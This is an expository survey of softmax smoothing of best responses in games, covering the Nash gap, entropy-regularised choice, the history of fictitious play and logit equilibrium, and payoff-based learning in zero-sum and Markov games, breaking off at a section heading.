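# Softmax smoothing of best responses in games, and how its bias grows with the horizon

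## The game, the best response and the softmax rule

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the opponent's current strategy. Many learning rules move each player step by step towards a best response. A large family of these rules instead uses a softened best response, computed with the softmax formula, which gives better actions a higher probability but never gives one action all of it. Softening makes learning steadier. It also keeps players trying every action, which matters when they can only learn an action's payoff by using it. However, players who soften their responses generally settle near a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other) rather than at one.

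How large is the remaining distance, and how does it depend on the amount of softening, the number of actions and the length of the game? Can a learning rule close that distance while keeping the benefits of softening, and how many plays would it need?

### A game of one move

The simplest setting is the two-player zero-sum matrix game. Each player has a finite list of actions, and both choose simultaneously. A table gives player 1's payoff for every pair of actions, and player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, scale the table so that every payoff lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number does not change which strategy is best. The same scale applies from here on, and A is the larger of the two players' numbers of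 actions.

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who notices, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 earns (2p − 1)(2q − 1) on average.

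By that formula, player 1's best response is to always play heads if q is above one half and always play tails if q is below it. If q is exactly one half, every strategy earns player 1 zero, so every strategy is a best response. The same holds for player 2 with heads and tails swapped. The only pair of strategies that are best responses to each other is therefore p = q = 1/2, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

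Learning rules rarely reach an exact equilibrium, and the Nash gap measures how far off they are. It is the sum over the players of what each could gain by switching to an exact best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In matching pennies it equals |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. Suppose player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows it half the time. Both earn zero on average, as they would in equilibrium, so their earnings don't reveal the gap. But player 2 could earn 0.2 a round by always showing tails, and player 1 couldn't gain by switching, so the Nash gap is 0.2.

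Some papers define the gap as the larger of the players' possible gains instead of the sum. One is *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), which studies how exploitable players become when they learn by imitation. With two players, the sum is at most twice the maximum, so a bound on one easily converts into a bound on the other.

### The softmax

Let q(a) be a player's estimate of what action a pays against the opponent's current strategy. An exact best response puts all its probability on the action with the largest q(a). The softmax with temperature τ spreads the probability over all of them:

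probability of a = exp(q(a)/τ) / (sum of exp(q(b)/τ) over all actions b)

Adding the same constant to every q(a) doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between payoffs matter. As τ falls towards 0, the probability concentrates on the best action and the softmax approaches the hard maximum. As τ grows, the probabilities become more equal. When the q(a) are the true payoffs against the opponent's current strategy, the softmax gives the smoothed best response.

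The rule has many names, including Boltzmann distribution and logit choice rule, but the differences in notation are more likely to mislead. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, write the formula with an inverse temperature, λ = 1/τ. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) uses the letter τ itself for the inverse, so a large τ in that paper means play close to the exact best response, the opposite of its meaning here.

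Softening a best response makes it less sensitive to small changes in the opponent's play. In matching pennies, if player 2 shows heads 51% of the time, heads pays player 1 0.02 on average and tails pays −0.02, so the exact best response is always heads. At 49% it is always tails. A player who has to estimate how often player 2 shows heads from noisy results will keep switching between the two. With τ = 0.1, the softmax moves only from 60% heads to 40% heads as player 2 goes from 51% to 49% heads. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, prove in general that if no payoff estimate changes by more than x, the absolute changes in the softmax probabilities, added up over all actions, come to at most x/τ. In the example x is 0.04, so the limit is 0.4, and the actual change is 0.395.

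Another problem with the hard maximum is that it does not pick out a single strategy at an exact tie. Gao and Pavel give this as the usual reason for adding a smoothing term to the maximisation, since many learning rules need a unique best response.

### Softmax as a maximum

The exponential formula may look like one arbitrary way of softening among many, but it is the exact solution of a simple problem. The entropy of a strategy π is

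H(π) = −(sum of π(a) log π(a) over all actions a)

with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its highest value, log n, when n actions are equally likely. Now give the player a bonus for randomising. Instead of the expected payoff alone, the player maximises the expected payoff plus τ times the entropy:

(sum of π(a) q(a)) + τ H(π)

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* contains the derivation in full, and it is short. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero. This gives

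q(a) − τ (log π(a) + 1) − μ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives exp(q(a)/τ) times a constant that is the same for every action. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines the constant and gives the softmax. Entropy is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. The slope of entropy is also infinite at probability zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to an unused action always increases the entropy bonus by more than it reduces the payoff. The softmax therefore gives every action a positive probability.

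Substituting the softmax into the objective gives its maximum value, τ log(sum of exp(q(a)/τ)), called the log-sum-exp. It is a smooth approximation to the largest q(a). Akbaş and colleagues note that it is at least the largest q(a) and exceeds it by at most τ log n.

### What one softmax decision costs

The player receives the expected payoff but not the entropy bonus, and the softmax gives a lower expected payoff than the hard maximum. The size of this gap follows from the maximisation in two steps.

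Consider the strategy that always plays the best action. Its entropy is zero, so its score in the problem with the bonus is simply the largest payoff, max q. The softmax has the highest score of any strategy, so its score is at least as large:

(softmax's expected payoff) + τ × (softmax's entropy) ≥ max q

Moving the entropy term to the other side bounds the loss, max q minus the softmax's expected payoff, by τ times the softmax's entropy. The entropy over n actions is at most log n, and no player has more than A actions, so one softmax decision loses at most τ log A against the hard maximum.

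With two actions there is no need for a bound, because the loss has an exact formula. Let the better action pay d more than the worse one. As Gao and Pavel note, the two-action softmax is the logistic function of the payoff difference, so the player picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(d/τ)) and loses d each time. The expected loss is

d / (1 + exp(d/τ))

| Payoff difference d | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
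|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 0.13 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| 0.64 | 0.139 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.036 | under 0.00000001 |

For d = 1, the loss is about 0.12 at τ = 0.5 and negligible at τ = 0.1. The loss falls much more slowly for smaller differences, so the d = 1 row alone understates the loss from softening at moderately low temperatures. At τ = 0.1, the loss for a difference of 0.13 is about 600 times the loss for a difference of 1.

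The expected loss is small when d is large, because the softmax rarely makes the mistake, and also when d is tiny, because the mistake matters little even though the softmax makes it almost half the time. The loss is largest in between, at d ≈ 1.28τ, where it is about 0.28τ. Lowering the temperature shrinks this maximum only in proportion to τ and moves it to smaller payoff differences.

For two actions, the true worst-case loss is therefore 0.28τ, less than half the general bound of τ log 2 ≈ 0.69τ. With more actions, the loss is largest when one action is best and all the others trail it by the same amount. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a worst case of about 1.10τ for 10 actions, against a bound of 2.30τ, and about 4.42τ for 1,000 actions, against a bound of 6.91τ. The worst-case loss grows roughly logarithmically with the number of actions, because many mediocre actions,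 each with a small probability, together take a good deal of play away from the best one.

The softmax loses the most payoff when two actions are nearly tied, and near-ties are normal in games with mixed equilibria. A player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must earn the same from both, or else would drop the worse one. As play approaches such an equilibrium, the payoff differences shrink towards zero, passing through the range where the softmax loses the most. In matching pennies, softmax players still settle at the equilibrium, because it is an even split, which is also how the softmax responds to a tie. Where the equilibrium calls for a 70–30 split, two softmax players settle at a different pair of strategies, called the logit equilibrium.

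### Games with many steps

Most situations of interest last longer than one move. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a model for them, also called a Markov game, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. At every step the game is in one of a finite number of states, and the two players choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine the payoffs and the probability of moving to each next state. A strategy now assigns a probability to every action in every state. It can ignore how the players reached that state, because Shapley proved that the game has an equilibrium in such strategies.

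In Shapley's version, every step carries some chance that the game ends. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021), a set of lecture notes that restates the 1953 proof, shows how this bounds the expected total payoff. If no payoff exceeds M and the chance of stopping is never below s, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + ⋯ = M/s. Later work mostly replaces the stopping chance with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. The same bound holds with 1 − γ in place of s, so when payoffs are at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ).

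That number is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Later steps still have some effect, but for an acceptable error ε, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a safe cutoff length of the effective horizon times ln(2/((1 − γ)ε)). For ε = 0.1, this is about 53 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 760 at γ = 0.99.

A player's q-function gives, for each state and each of the player's own actions, the expected discounted total payoff from taking that action now while both players otherwise follow their current strategies. It replaces the payoff estimate q(a) from the one-move game, and a player can apply the softmax to it in each state. The Nash gap is defined as before, with expected discounted totals in place of single payoffs.

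Shapley's proof also contains a method for solving such games, called minimax value iteration. It uses the value of a matrix game, which is the largest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. The method starts with any guess v(s) of what each state s is worth to player 1. For each state, it then builds a matrix game in which the payoff for a pair of actions is the immediate payoff plus γ times the expected v of the next state. The value of this game becomes the new v(s), and the process repeats.

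The method works because each round shrinks the errors by the factor γ. Suppose the guess is off by at most δ in every state. The guess is multiplied by γ before it enters each table, so no entry is off by more than γδ. The value of a matrix game never moves by more than the largest change in its entries, so the new guess is also off by at most γδ. The procedure therefore leaves only one set of values unchanged, and every starting guess leads to it. Once the values have settled, solving each state's table once more gives an equilibrium strategy. In turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state, solving a table reduces to taking a maximum or minimum, and the factor is still γ. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (2026) covers games of this kind.

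Starting from v = 0, the method needs at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 to bring every state's value within 0.1 of its true value. At γ = 0.99 this upper bound rises to 688 rounds, because each round removes a smaller fraction of the error and the values can be ten times as large.

Chen and colleagues point out two limits of the method that matter for learning. It requires complete knowledge of the transition probabilities, and its solution ignores how the actual opponent plays. A learner who knows neither the transition probabilities nor the opponent's strategy must estimate the q-function from experience and respond to the estimates, and a softmax is a natural way to respond. Each softmax response can lose up to τ log A, and the players make one at every step, so the bias grows with the effective horizon.

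## Softened best responses and the equilibrium they settle at, 1951 to 1995

Economists began softening best responses to fix problems with fictitious play, an older learning rule that uses exact best responses. The mathematician George W. Brown described it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and in a 1951 article. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each player's beliefs are the frequencies with which the opponent has used each action. The player treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays an exact best response to it.

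Brown had the players update in turn, so one of them already knew the other's newest move. Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that almost all later work has the players update simultaneously.

### Why the frequencies approach equilibrium in zero-sum games

Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that when two players use fictitious play in any zero-sum game, their action frequencies approach equilibrium, whichever way they update. She tracks the total payoff each action would have earned against all of the opponent's past moves. Let G be player 1's highest total minus the lowest total player 2 could have held player 1 to by repeating a single action. After t rounds, G/t is the Nash gap of the players' frequencies, so it is enough to show that G grows more slowly than t.

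The rounds can be divided into long stretches of equal length L. If every action of both players is a best response at least once during a stretch, all the totals are close together at its end, because payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and no total can change by more than L in L rounds. G is then at most 4L. If some action is never a best response during the stretch, nobody plays it, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game for those L rounds. Assuming the theorem holds for smaller games, G then rises by only a small fraction of L. At worst, G therefore grows slowly from 4L, and G/t eventually falls below any positive target. The induction starts from the game with one action each, where there is no gap.

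The argument also gives a very slow convergence rate. For a target gap of ε, each extra action multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by a factor proportional to 1/ε. From this argument, Shapiro showed in 1958 that when the players have m and n actions, the gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, and reaching a gap of 0.1 could take around 10^18 rounds, ignoring constants.

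Fictitious play often converges much faster in actual games. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order, both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact counts. After 900 rounds, each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and the Nash gap of these frequencies is 0.044. At the end of each run of scissors, the gap is 4/(3√t), where t is the number of rounds played.

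### Karlin's conjecture is false

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at the rate t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The conjecture was plausible partly because a variant of fictitious play that adds random noise to the totals before picking the best action achieves that rate.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player has n actions, and player 1 earns 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. They found that the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). But their example works only if an adversary breaks ties between best responses in the most damaging way, which changes from round to round. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono argued in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that the conjecture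 was probably true for a fixed tie-breaking rule, and proved it for a class of games that includes the one Daskalakis and Pan used.

Wang refuted that weaker form too, using a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round. The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time, moves to the next, and eventually returns, and the payoffs linking the copies cancel much of the progress made in each.

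In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that this slowdown has no limit. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), so no single exponent can cover all zero-sum games. Twenty actions are enough for t^(−1/4), and 76 for t^(−1/8). The best response in these games is unique in every round after the first. They also checked the construction in the proof language Lean. Karlin's rate does hold for some families, including the generalised rock-paper-scissors games that Lazarsfeld and three co-authors analysed in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, but nobody has a general description of the games for which it holds.

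### A game in which even the frequencies cycle

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge to an equilibrium. In Shapley's 1964 example, each player picks a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match. Player 2 earns 1 by picking 3 against 1, 1 against 2, or 2 against 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

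If both players start with 1, player 2 soon does better with 3, so player 1 follows to 3, and player 2 then moves to 2. Play passes through six pairs of choices before returning to the start. Each run has to be long enough to outweigh the history before it. In the limit, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, which makes each full cycle nearly ten times as long as the last. Recent play therefore always dominates the averages, and each number's share of a player's choices swings between about 13% and 59% forever instead of settling at a third.

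Shapley's argument covers a class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, and it doesn't depend on how the players break ties. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the runs grow by only two rounds at a time, so each new run changes the averages less than the one before.

### Beliefs that settle while play does not

Even where fictitious play succeeds, only the players' action frequencies approach equilibrium. After 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies have a Nash gap of 0.044, but both players have just played scissors 59 times in a row. Either player could have won all 59 rounds by switching to rock. The strategies they are playing have a Nash gap of 2, the largest possible in this game, and that gap stays at 2 forever.

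In *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (1992; journal version 1993), Fudenberg and Kreps argued that this should not count as learning to play a mixed strategy. They also objected that the players' moves can be strongly correlated even though the players choose independently. In the rock-paper-scissors example the two players tie every round, whereas players who each chose at random with equal probabilities would tie a third of the time. The problem is worse with three or more players, since a player's best response depends on how the others' moves are correlated.

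The frequencies may not settle at one point, because Robinson proved only that their Nash gap vanishes, and a game can have many equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives an example with a particular tie-breaking rule, where one action's share is a half at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and two thirds midway between them.

Fudenberg and Kreps therefore imposed a stronger condition, that the strategies players intend to use in each round should converge. They showed that only Nash equilibria can be limits in this sense. But it is hard to see why players would ever reach a mixed equilibrium. A player who maximises exactly plays a single action unless their beliefs match the equilibrium perfectly, and then they are indifferent, so any mixture is as good as the equilibrium one.

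Fudenberg and Kreps took their remedy from the economist John Harsanyi. In each round, every player's payoffs receive a small random shock that only that player sees. The player then strictly prefers one action and plays it, but the choice looks random to opponents. As beliefs drift, the probability of each action changes smoothly instead of jumping between 0 and 1. For two-player games with two actions each and a single, mixed equilibrium, Fudenberg and Kreps proved that learning processes close to fictitious play converge to that equilibrium with probability one.

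The softmax arises when the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, because the probability that action a comes out best is then exactly proportional to exp(q(a)/τ). So a player who uses the softmax behaves like one who maximises exactly but has private shocks of typical size τ. Replacing the best response in fictitious play with the softmax gives smooth fictitious play. Proofs that it converges in wider classes of games appeared from 2002 onwards.

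### A guarantee against any opponent

Fudenberg and Levine had a different reason for smoothing. Fictitious play assumes that the opponent's behaviour follows a fixed distribution, and an opponent who knows this can exploit it. In matching pennies, such an opponent can predict each move and win every round. The player then loses 1 each time, although always showing the better side would have at least broken even. Their later paper *Conditional Universal Consistency* notes that an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule this way, so a rule that is safe against every opponent must sometimes randomise.

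Fudenberg and Levine (1995) showed in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* that a player who softens best responses earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's whole record, whatever the opponent does. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff against the opponent's past action frequencies, which is the softmax applied to beliefs.

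A short calculation shows how near. Let M be the log-sum-exp of the average payoffs that each action would have earned so far, and follow t × M from round to round. It rises in round t by at most

(the player's expected payoff) + τ × (entropy of the player's strategy) + 2/(τt)

The last term covers the curvature of the log-sum-exp, which is at most proportional to 1/τ. M is never below the best action's average payoff, and entropy is never above log A. Adding up T rounds therefore shows that the player's average expected payoff falls short of the best action's by at most

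τ log A + 2(1 + ln T)/(τT)

With two actions and τ = 0.1, this comes to 0.09 after 10,000 rounds, of which 0.069 remains however long play continues. In a zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the players' average strategies is the sum of their shortfalls, so if both use this rule, the gap ends up no larger than 2τ log A.

### The logit equilibrium as a description of people

When play settles under smooth fictitious play, beliefs come to match it, and each player's strategy is the smoothed best response to the other's. This is called a logit equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one because the softmax is continuous, and a zero-sum game has exactly one at each τ. Subtracting the opponent's entropy bonus from each player's payoff makes the game with bonuses zero-sum again without changing either player's choices. The entropy terms make the payoff strictly concave in one player's strategy and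 strictly convex in the other's, so it has only one saddle point.

In the same year as Fudenberg and Levine's paper, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995) arrived at this equilibrium by studying human behaviour. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* assumes that people make mistakes, that mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and that everyone correctly anticipates everyone else's mistakes. The model predicts the logit equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the limiting case in which people stop making mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to reach it. The temperature is then a parameter to estimate from data.

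The data they fitted included experiments by Jack Ochs, in which people played matching pennies with one player earning more for matching on one side of the coin than on the other. For example, let player 1 earn 9 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while player 2 earns 1 for any mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 still shows heads half the time, because player 1's mixture has to keep player 2 indifferent and player 2's payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game. Only player 2's play changes, from 50% heads to 10%. Ochs's subjects in the role of player 1 instead favoured the side that paid more, and those in the role of player 2 chose that side more often than in the Nash equilibrium.

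The logit equilibrium has both departures at every temperature above zero. If player 1 showed heads half the time or less, player 2 would show heads at least half the time. Heads would then pay player 1 far more than tails, so player 1 would show it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Player 1 must therefore favour heads. The softmax favours an action only if it pays more, and heads pays player 1 more only if player 2 shows it over 10% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated a single temperature for both players by maximum likelihood.

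Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) give this reading some support. They found that a version of the equilibrium for games with several moves explains the choices of contestants on the television show *The Price Is Right*, where the stakes are high, so the pattern is not confined to laboratories with small payments. However, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that if the distribution of the payoff shocks is unrestricted, it can be chosen to fit any behaviour in a single game. A good fit is therefore evidence only to the extent that the form of the errors was fixed beforehand, as it is with the softmax.

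The Nash gap at a logit equilibrium is the same size whether the equilibrium is used to predict how people play or to choose a strategy that opponents cannot exploit. It counts as a loss only for the second use, and the next step is to bound it.

### The bound of 2τ log A

The regularised Nash gap adds up what each player could gain by switching when payoffs include τ times the player's own entropy. Take any pair of strategies. As in the earlier bound for one softmax decision, the payoff of an exact best response is at most the highest payoff-plus-bonus the player could reach:

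(best-response payoff) ≤ (current payoff) + τ × (current entropy) + (regularised gain)

Moving the current payoff to the left leaves the player's ordinary gain from switching. It is at most the regularised gain plus τ times the entropy of the player's current strategy. Adding the two players together, and using the fact that neither entropy exceeds log A, gives

Nash gap ≤ regularised Nash gap + 2τ log A

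This holds for every pair of strategies, including those on the way to equilibrium. With ten actions and τ = 0.1, players whose regularised gap is 0.01 have a Nash gap of at most 0.47, and nearly all of that bound comes from the temperature. At the logit equilibrium the regularised gap is zero, so the smoothing bias is at most 2τ log A.

The bias itself has an exact formula. At a logit equilibrium, each player's payoffs satisfy q(a) = τ log π(a) + c, where π(a) is the probability of action a and c is the same for every action. The best action is then the most probable one, and the player's loss, max q minus the expected payoff, is

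τ × (H(π) + log π_max)

where π_max is the probability of the most likely action. The Nash gap is the sum of this over the two players. It is zero if a player's actions are all equally likely, and it also vanishes as a strategy approaches a single action. It is largest for uneven mixtures in between.

### Three games, three sizes of bias

In symmetric matching pennies, softmax players settle at playing each action half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium, so the bias is zero at every temperature, although the bound is still 0.139 at τ = 0.1.

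**A strict pure equilibrium.** An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by switching to anything else. Let each player have a good and a bad action. Player 1 earns 1 if only player 2 picks the bad action, −1 if only player 1 does, and 0 otherwise, and player 2 earns the opposite. The bad action costs its user exactly 1 whatever the other does, so both players pick the good one in equilibrium. The earlier formula for one softmax decision between two actions, with d = 1, applies to each player, so the Nash gap is

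2/(1 + exp(1/τ))

This is 0.00009 at τ = 0.1. Other strict pure equilibria behave similarly, with the smallest payoff loss from switching replacing the 1 in the exponent, because the payoff differences hardly change as τ falls. The error in single-agent decision problems is exponentially small for the same reason.

Consider a zero-sum game in which player 1 earns 1 if both players play their first action, 1/3 if both play their second, and 0 otherwise. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play their first actions. Player 1 expects to earn q from the first action and (1 − q)/3 from the second, and these are equal when q = 1/4. The same calculation for player 2 gives p = 1/4, so in equilibrium each player plays the first action with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4.

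At this equilibrium both players are indifferent, and a softmax player who is indifferent splits evenly. To produce odds of one to three, the softmax needs the second action to pay τ log 3 more than the first. Each player's payoff difference depends on the opponent's strategy, so the opponent has to be away from equilibrium by enough to create it. Player 1's first action pays (4q − 1)/3 more than the second, and player 2's pays (4p − 1)/3 less. Setting both differences equal to −τ log 3 gives, for small τ,

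p ≈ 1/4 + 0.82τ and q ≈ 1/4 − 0.82τ

Each player then uses the worse action about a quarter of the time and loses τ log 3 each time. The two players' average losses add up to (1/2)τ log 3 ≈ 0.55τ. At τ = 0.1, solving the softmax equations exactly gives p = 0.352 and q = 0.204. Player 1 loses 0.021 on average and player 2 loses 0.028, for a gap of 0.049.

| τ | Bound 2τ log 2 | Matching pennies | Strict pure equilibrium | Uneven mixture |
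|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.162 |
| 0.1 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.00009 | 0.049 |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0 | under 0.00000001 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0 | under 10^(−43) | 0.0055 |

Of the last two games, the one with the pure equilibrium has the larger bias at τ = 0.5. From τ = 0.1 down, the one with the uneven mixture has a far larger bias, which shrinks only about tenfold for each tenfold cut in temperature. That bias is also close to the largest possible with two actions per player. One softmax decision between two actions loses at most 0.28τ, so two players together lose at most 0.56τ.

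The 2τ log A bound is therefore about 2.5 times the actual gap in this game. But the gap is proportional to τ, so no sharper analysis can give a bound that is exponentially small for all games. Reducing the gap in this game to 0.01 requires a temperature of about 0.018. At that temperature, errors of only 0.01 in the payoff estimates can shift the softmax probabilities by as much as 0.55 in total, which is a serious problem for players who have to estimate their payoffs from noisy results.

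## Learning from one's own payoffs, 2002 to 2022

A player who uses smooth fictitious play must know the payoff table and see every move the opponent makes. Between 2002 and 2022, researchers proved that the rule converges in zero-sum games of any size, found versions that need only the player's own payoffs, and extended those versions to Markov games. All of these proofs replace the random learning process with a differential equation.

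### Smooth fictitious play as a differential equation

After t rounds, the next move shifts a player's action frequencies 1/(t+1) of the way towards the action just played. That action is random, but on average it equals the player's smoothed best response. Let x and y be the two players' frequencies, b₁ player 1's smoothed best response to y, and b₂ player 2's smoothed best response to x. As the steps shrink, the randomness averages out and the frequencies follow

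dx/dt = b₁ − x and dy/dt = b₂ − y

These equations are the smoothed best-response dynamics. Time in them grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because each round adds only 1/(t+1). One unit of time takes the players from round 100 to round 272, or from round 1,000 to round 2,718.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, used this link to prove convergence in four classes of games, including all two-player zero-sum games. Earlier proofs had covered only games with two actions per player. They also showed that private payoff shocks from almost any smooth distribution lead to the same choices as maximising the payoff plus some fixed concave bonus. Gumbel shocks correspond to the entropy bonus, which gives the softmax. The converse is false, because with four or more actions no distribution of shocks matches a bonus equal to the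 sum of the logarithms of the probabilities.

### Why the gap shrinks at any temperature

Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, proved convergence in zero-sum games by tracking the regularised Nash gap along the dynamics. Their calculation also implies that the gap falls at least as fast as exp(−t) at any temperature.

Player 1's share of the gap is what player 1 could add to payoff plus entropy bonus by switching to b₁. It changes for two reasons. Player 1 is moving towards b₁, and since payoff plus bonus is concave in player 1's strategy, going a small fraction of the way removes at least that fraction of the possible gain. Player 2 is moving too, which changes what player 1's actions pay. If u(x, y) is player 1's average payoff, player 2's movement changes player 1's possible gain, per unit of time, by

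u(b₁, b₂) − u(b₁, y) − u(x, b₂) + u(x, y)

Player 2's payoff is −u, so player 1's movement changes player 2's possible gain by the same expression with the opposite sign, and the two effects cancel in the sum. Only the reduction from each player's own movement remains, so the regularised gap shrinks at a rate at least equal to its own size, which gives the factor exp(−t).

With ten actions and τ = 0.1, the regularised gap starts at no more than 2.46, so it is below 0.01 after 5.5 units of time. Time here is the logarithm of the number of rounds, so this takes about 250 times as many rounds. This calculation doesn't give a rate for the actual learning process, because the differential equation leaves out the randomness of the moves.

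Low temperatures also make learning in steps less stable, which the equation does not show. In matching pennies, if player 2 shows heads slightly too often, player 1's smoothed response overreacts by a factor of about 1/τ. Player 2 then overreacts in the other direction, and the two circle the equilibrium. In continuous time the circles always shrink. Players who learn in steps move in a straight line during each step, which carries them outwards, so with a fixed step size the circles shrink only if the step is smaller than 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

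| Temperature τ | Circles per unit of time | Largest step size for which the circles shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.0002 |

Simulations in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) show the same pattern. With less smoothing, the resting point is closer to the Nash equilibrium, but play cycles more on the way there.

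The proof's central cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum, and this condition is hard to relax. Hofbauer and Hopkins proved that a mixed equilibrium is stable under every smoothing of this kind only if rescaling each player's payoffs can make the game zero-sum.

### Learning without seeing the opponent

The opponent's record is useful only for working out what each action pays, and a player can find that out by trying the actions. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, published in a journal the following year, turned this into a learning rule. Each player has an estimate q(a) for every action and a strategy π. After playing action a and receiving payoff R, the player makes two updates:

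q(a) ← q(a) + μ (R − q(a))

π ← π + λ (softmax of q − π)

Both step sizes shrink over time, and λ shrinks faster, so λ/μ goes to zero. For example, let μ = 1/t^0.6 and λ = 1/t. At round 10,000, an estimate reflects roughly the last 250 times the player used that action. If the player used it in every round, the strategies would have moved only about a fortieth of the way towards their targets over those 250 rounds. The opponent therefore looks almost stationary to the player, and the estimates catch up with the true payoffs. The strategies then follow the smoothed best-response dynamics as if the players knew those payoffs exactly.

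Leslie and Collins proved that in two-player zero-sum games this rule converges with probability one to the logit equilibrium at any temperature. It also converges to a logit equilibrium in games where any number of players all receive the same payoff. The players don't need to know the payoff table, or even that they have an opponent. They don't need to agree on step sizes either, as long as each learns payoffs faster than it changes strategy.

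The rule can fail to converge wherever the dynamics do, including in Shapley's 1964 game at low temperatures. Leslie and Collins found that softmax players converge in that game if one player changes strategy on a much slower timescale than the other.

Their later paper, *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (2005), removes the separate strategy, so each player plays the softmax of its current estimates. Estimates for rarely used actions would otherwise lag behind the others, so the player divides each step by the probability of the action it took. An action with a probability of 1% gets steps 100 times as large, and all the estimates move at the same average speed. This rule also converges to the logit equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

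The paper also proves that players who choose by estimated values alone cannot, in general, play a Nash equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, every action a player uses has the same expected payoff, so correct estimates don't determine how often to use each one. The smoothing bias in the earlier game with odds of one to three has the same cause, since softmax players can mix unevenly only when the payoffs differ, and at equilibrium they are equal.

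### What a low temperature does to the estimates

Lowering the temperature τ reduces the bias, but the same odds then correspond to smaller payoff differences, which are harder to tell from noise. The softmax can magnify errors in the payoff estimates by a factor of up to 1/τ, its Lipschitz constant, and the average of n payoffs between −1 and 1 has a standard error of at most 1/√n. A player may therefore need about 10,000 plays of each action at τ = 0.1, and a million at τ = 0.01, to keep the typical shift in strategy at 0.1 or below.

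Those plays are also harder to collect. An action whose payoff is 2 below that of the best one, the largest possible difference, has a probability of at most exp(−2/τ), which is about two in a billion at τ = 0.1. If the opponent's strategy changes and that action becomes the best one, a player with an outdated estimate will take a very long time to notice. Dividing the step by the probability makes each update larger but no more frequent, so it doesn't help.

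### Markov games and slowly changing values

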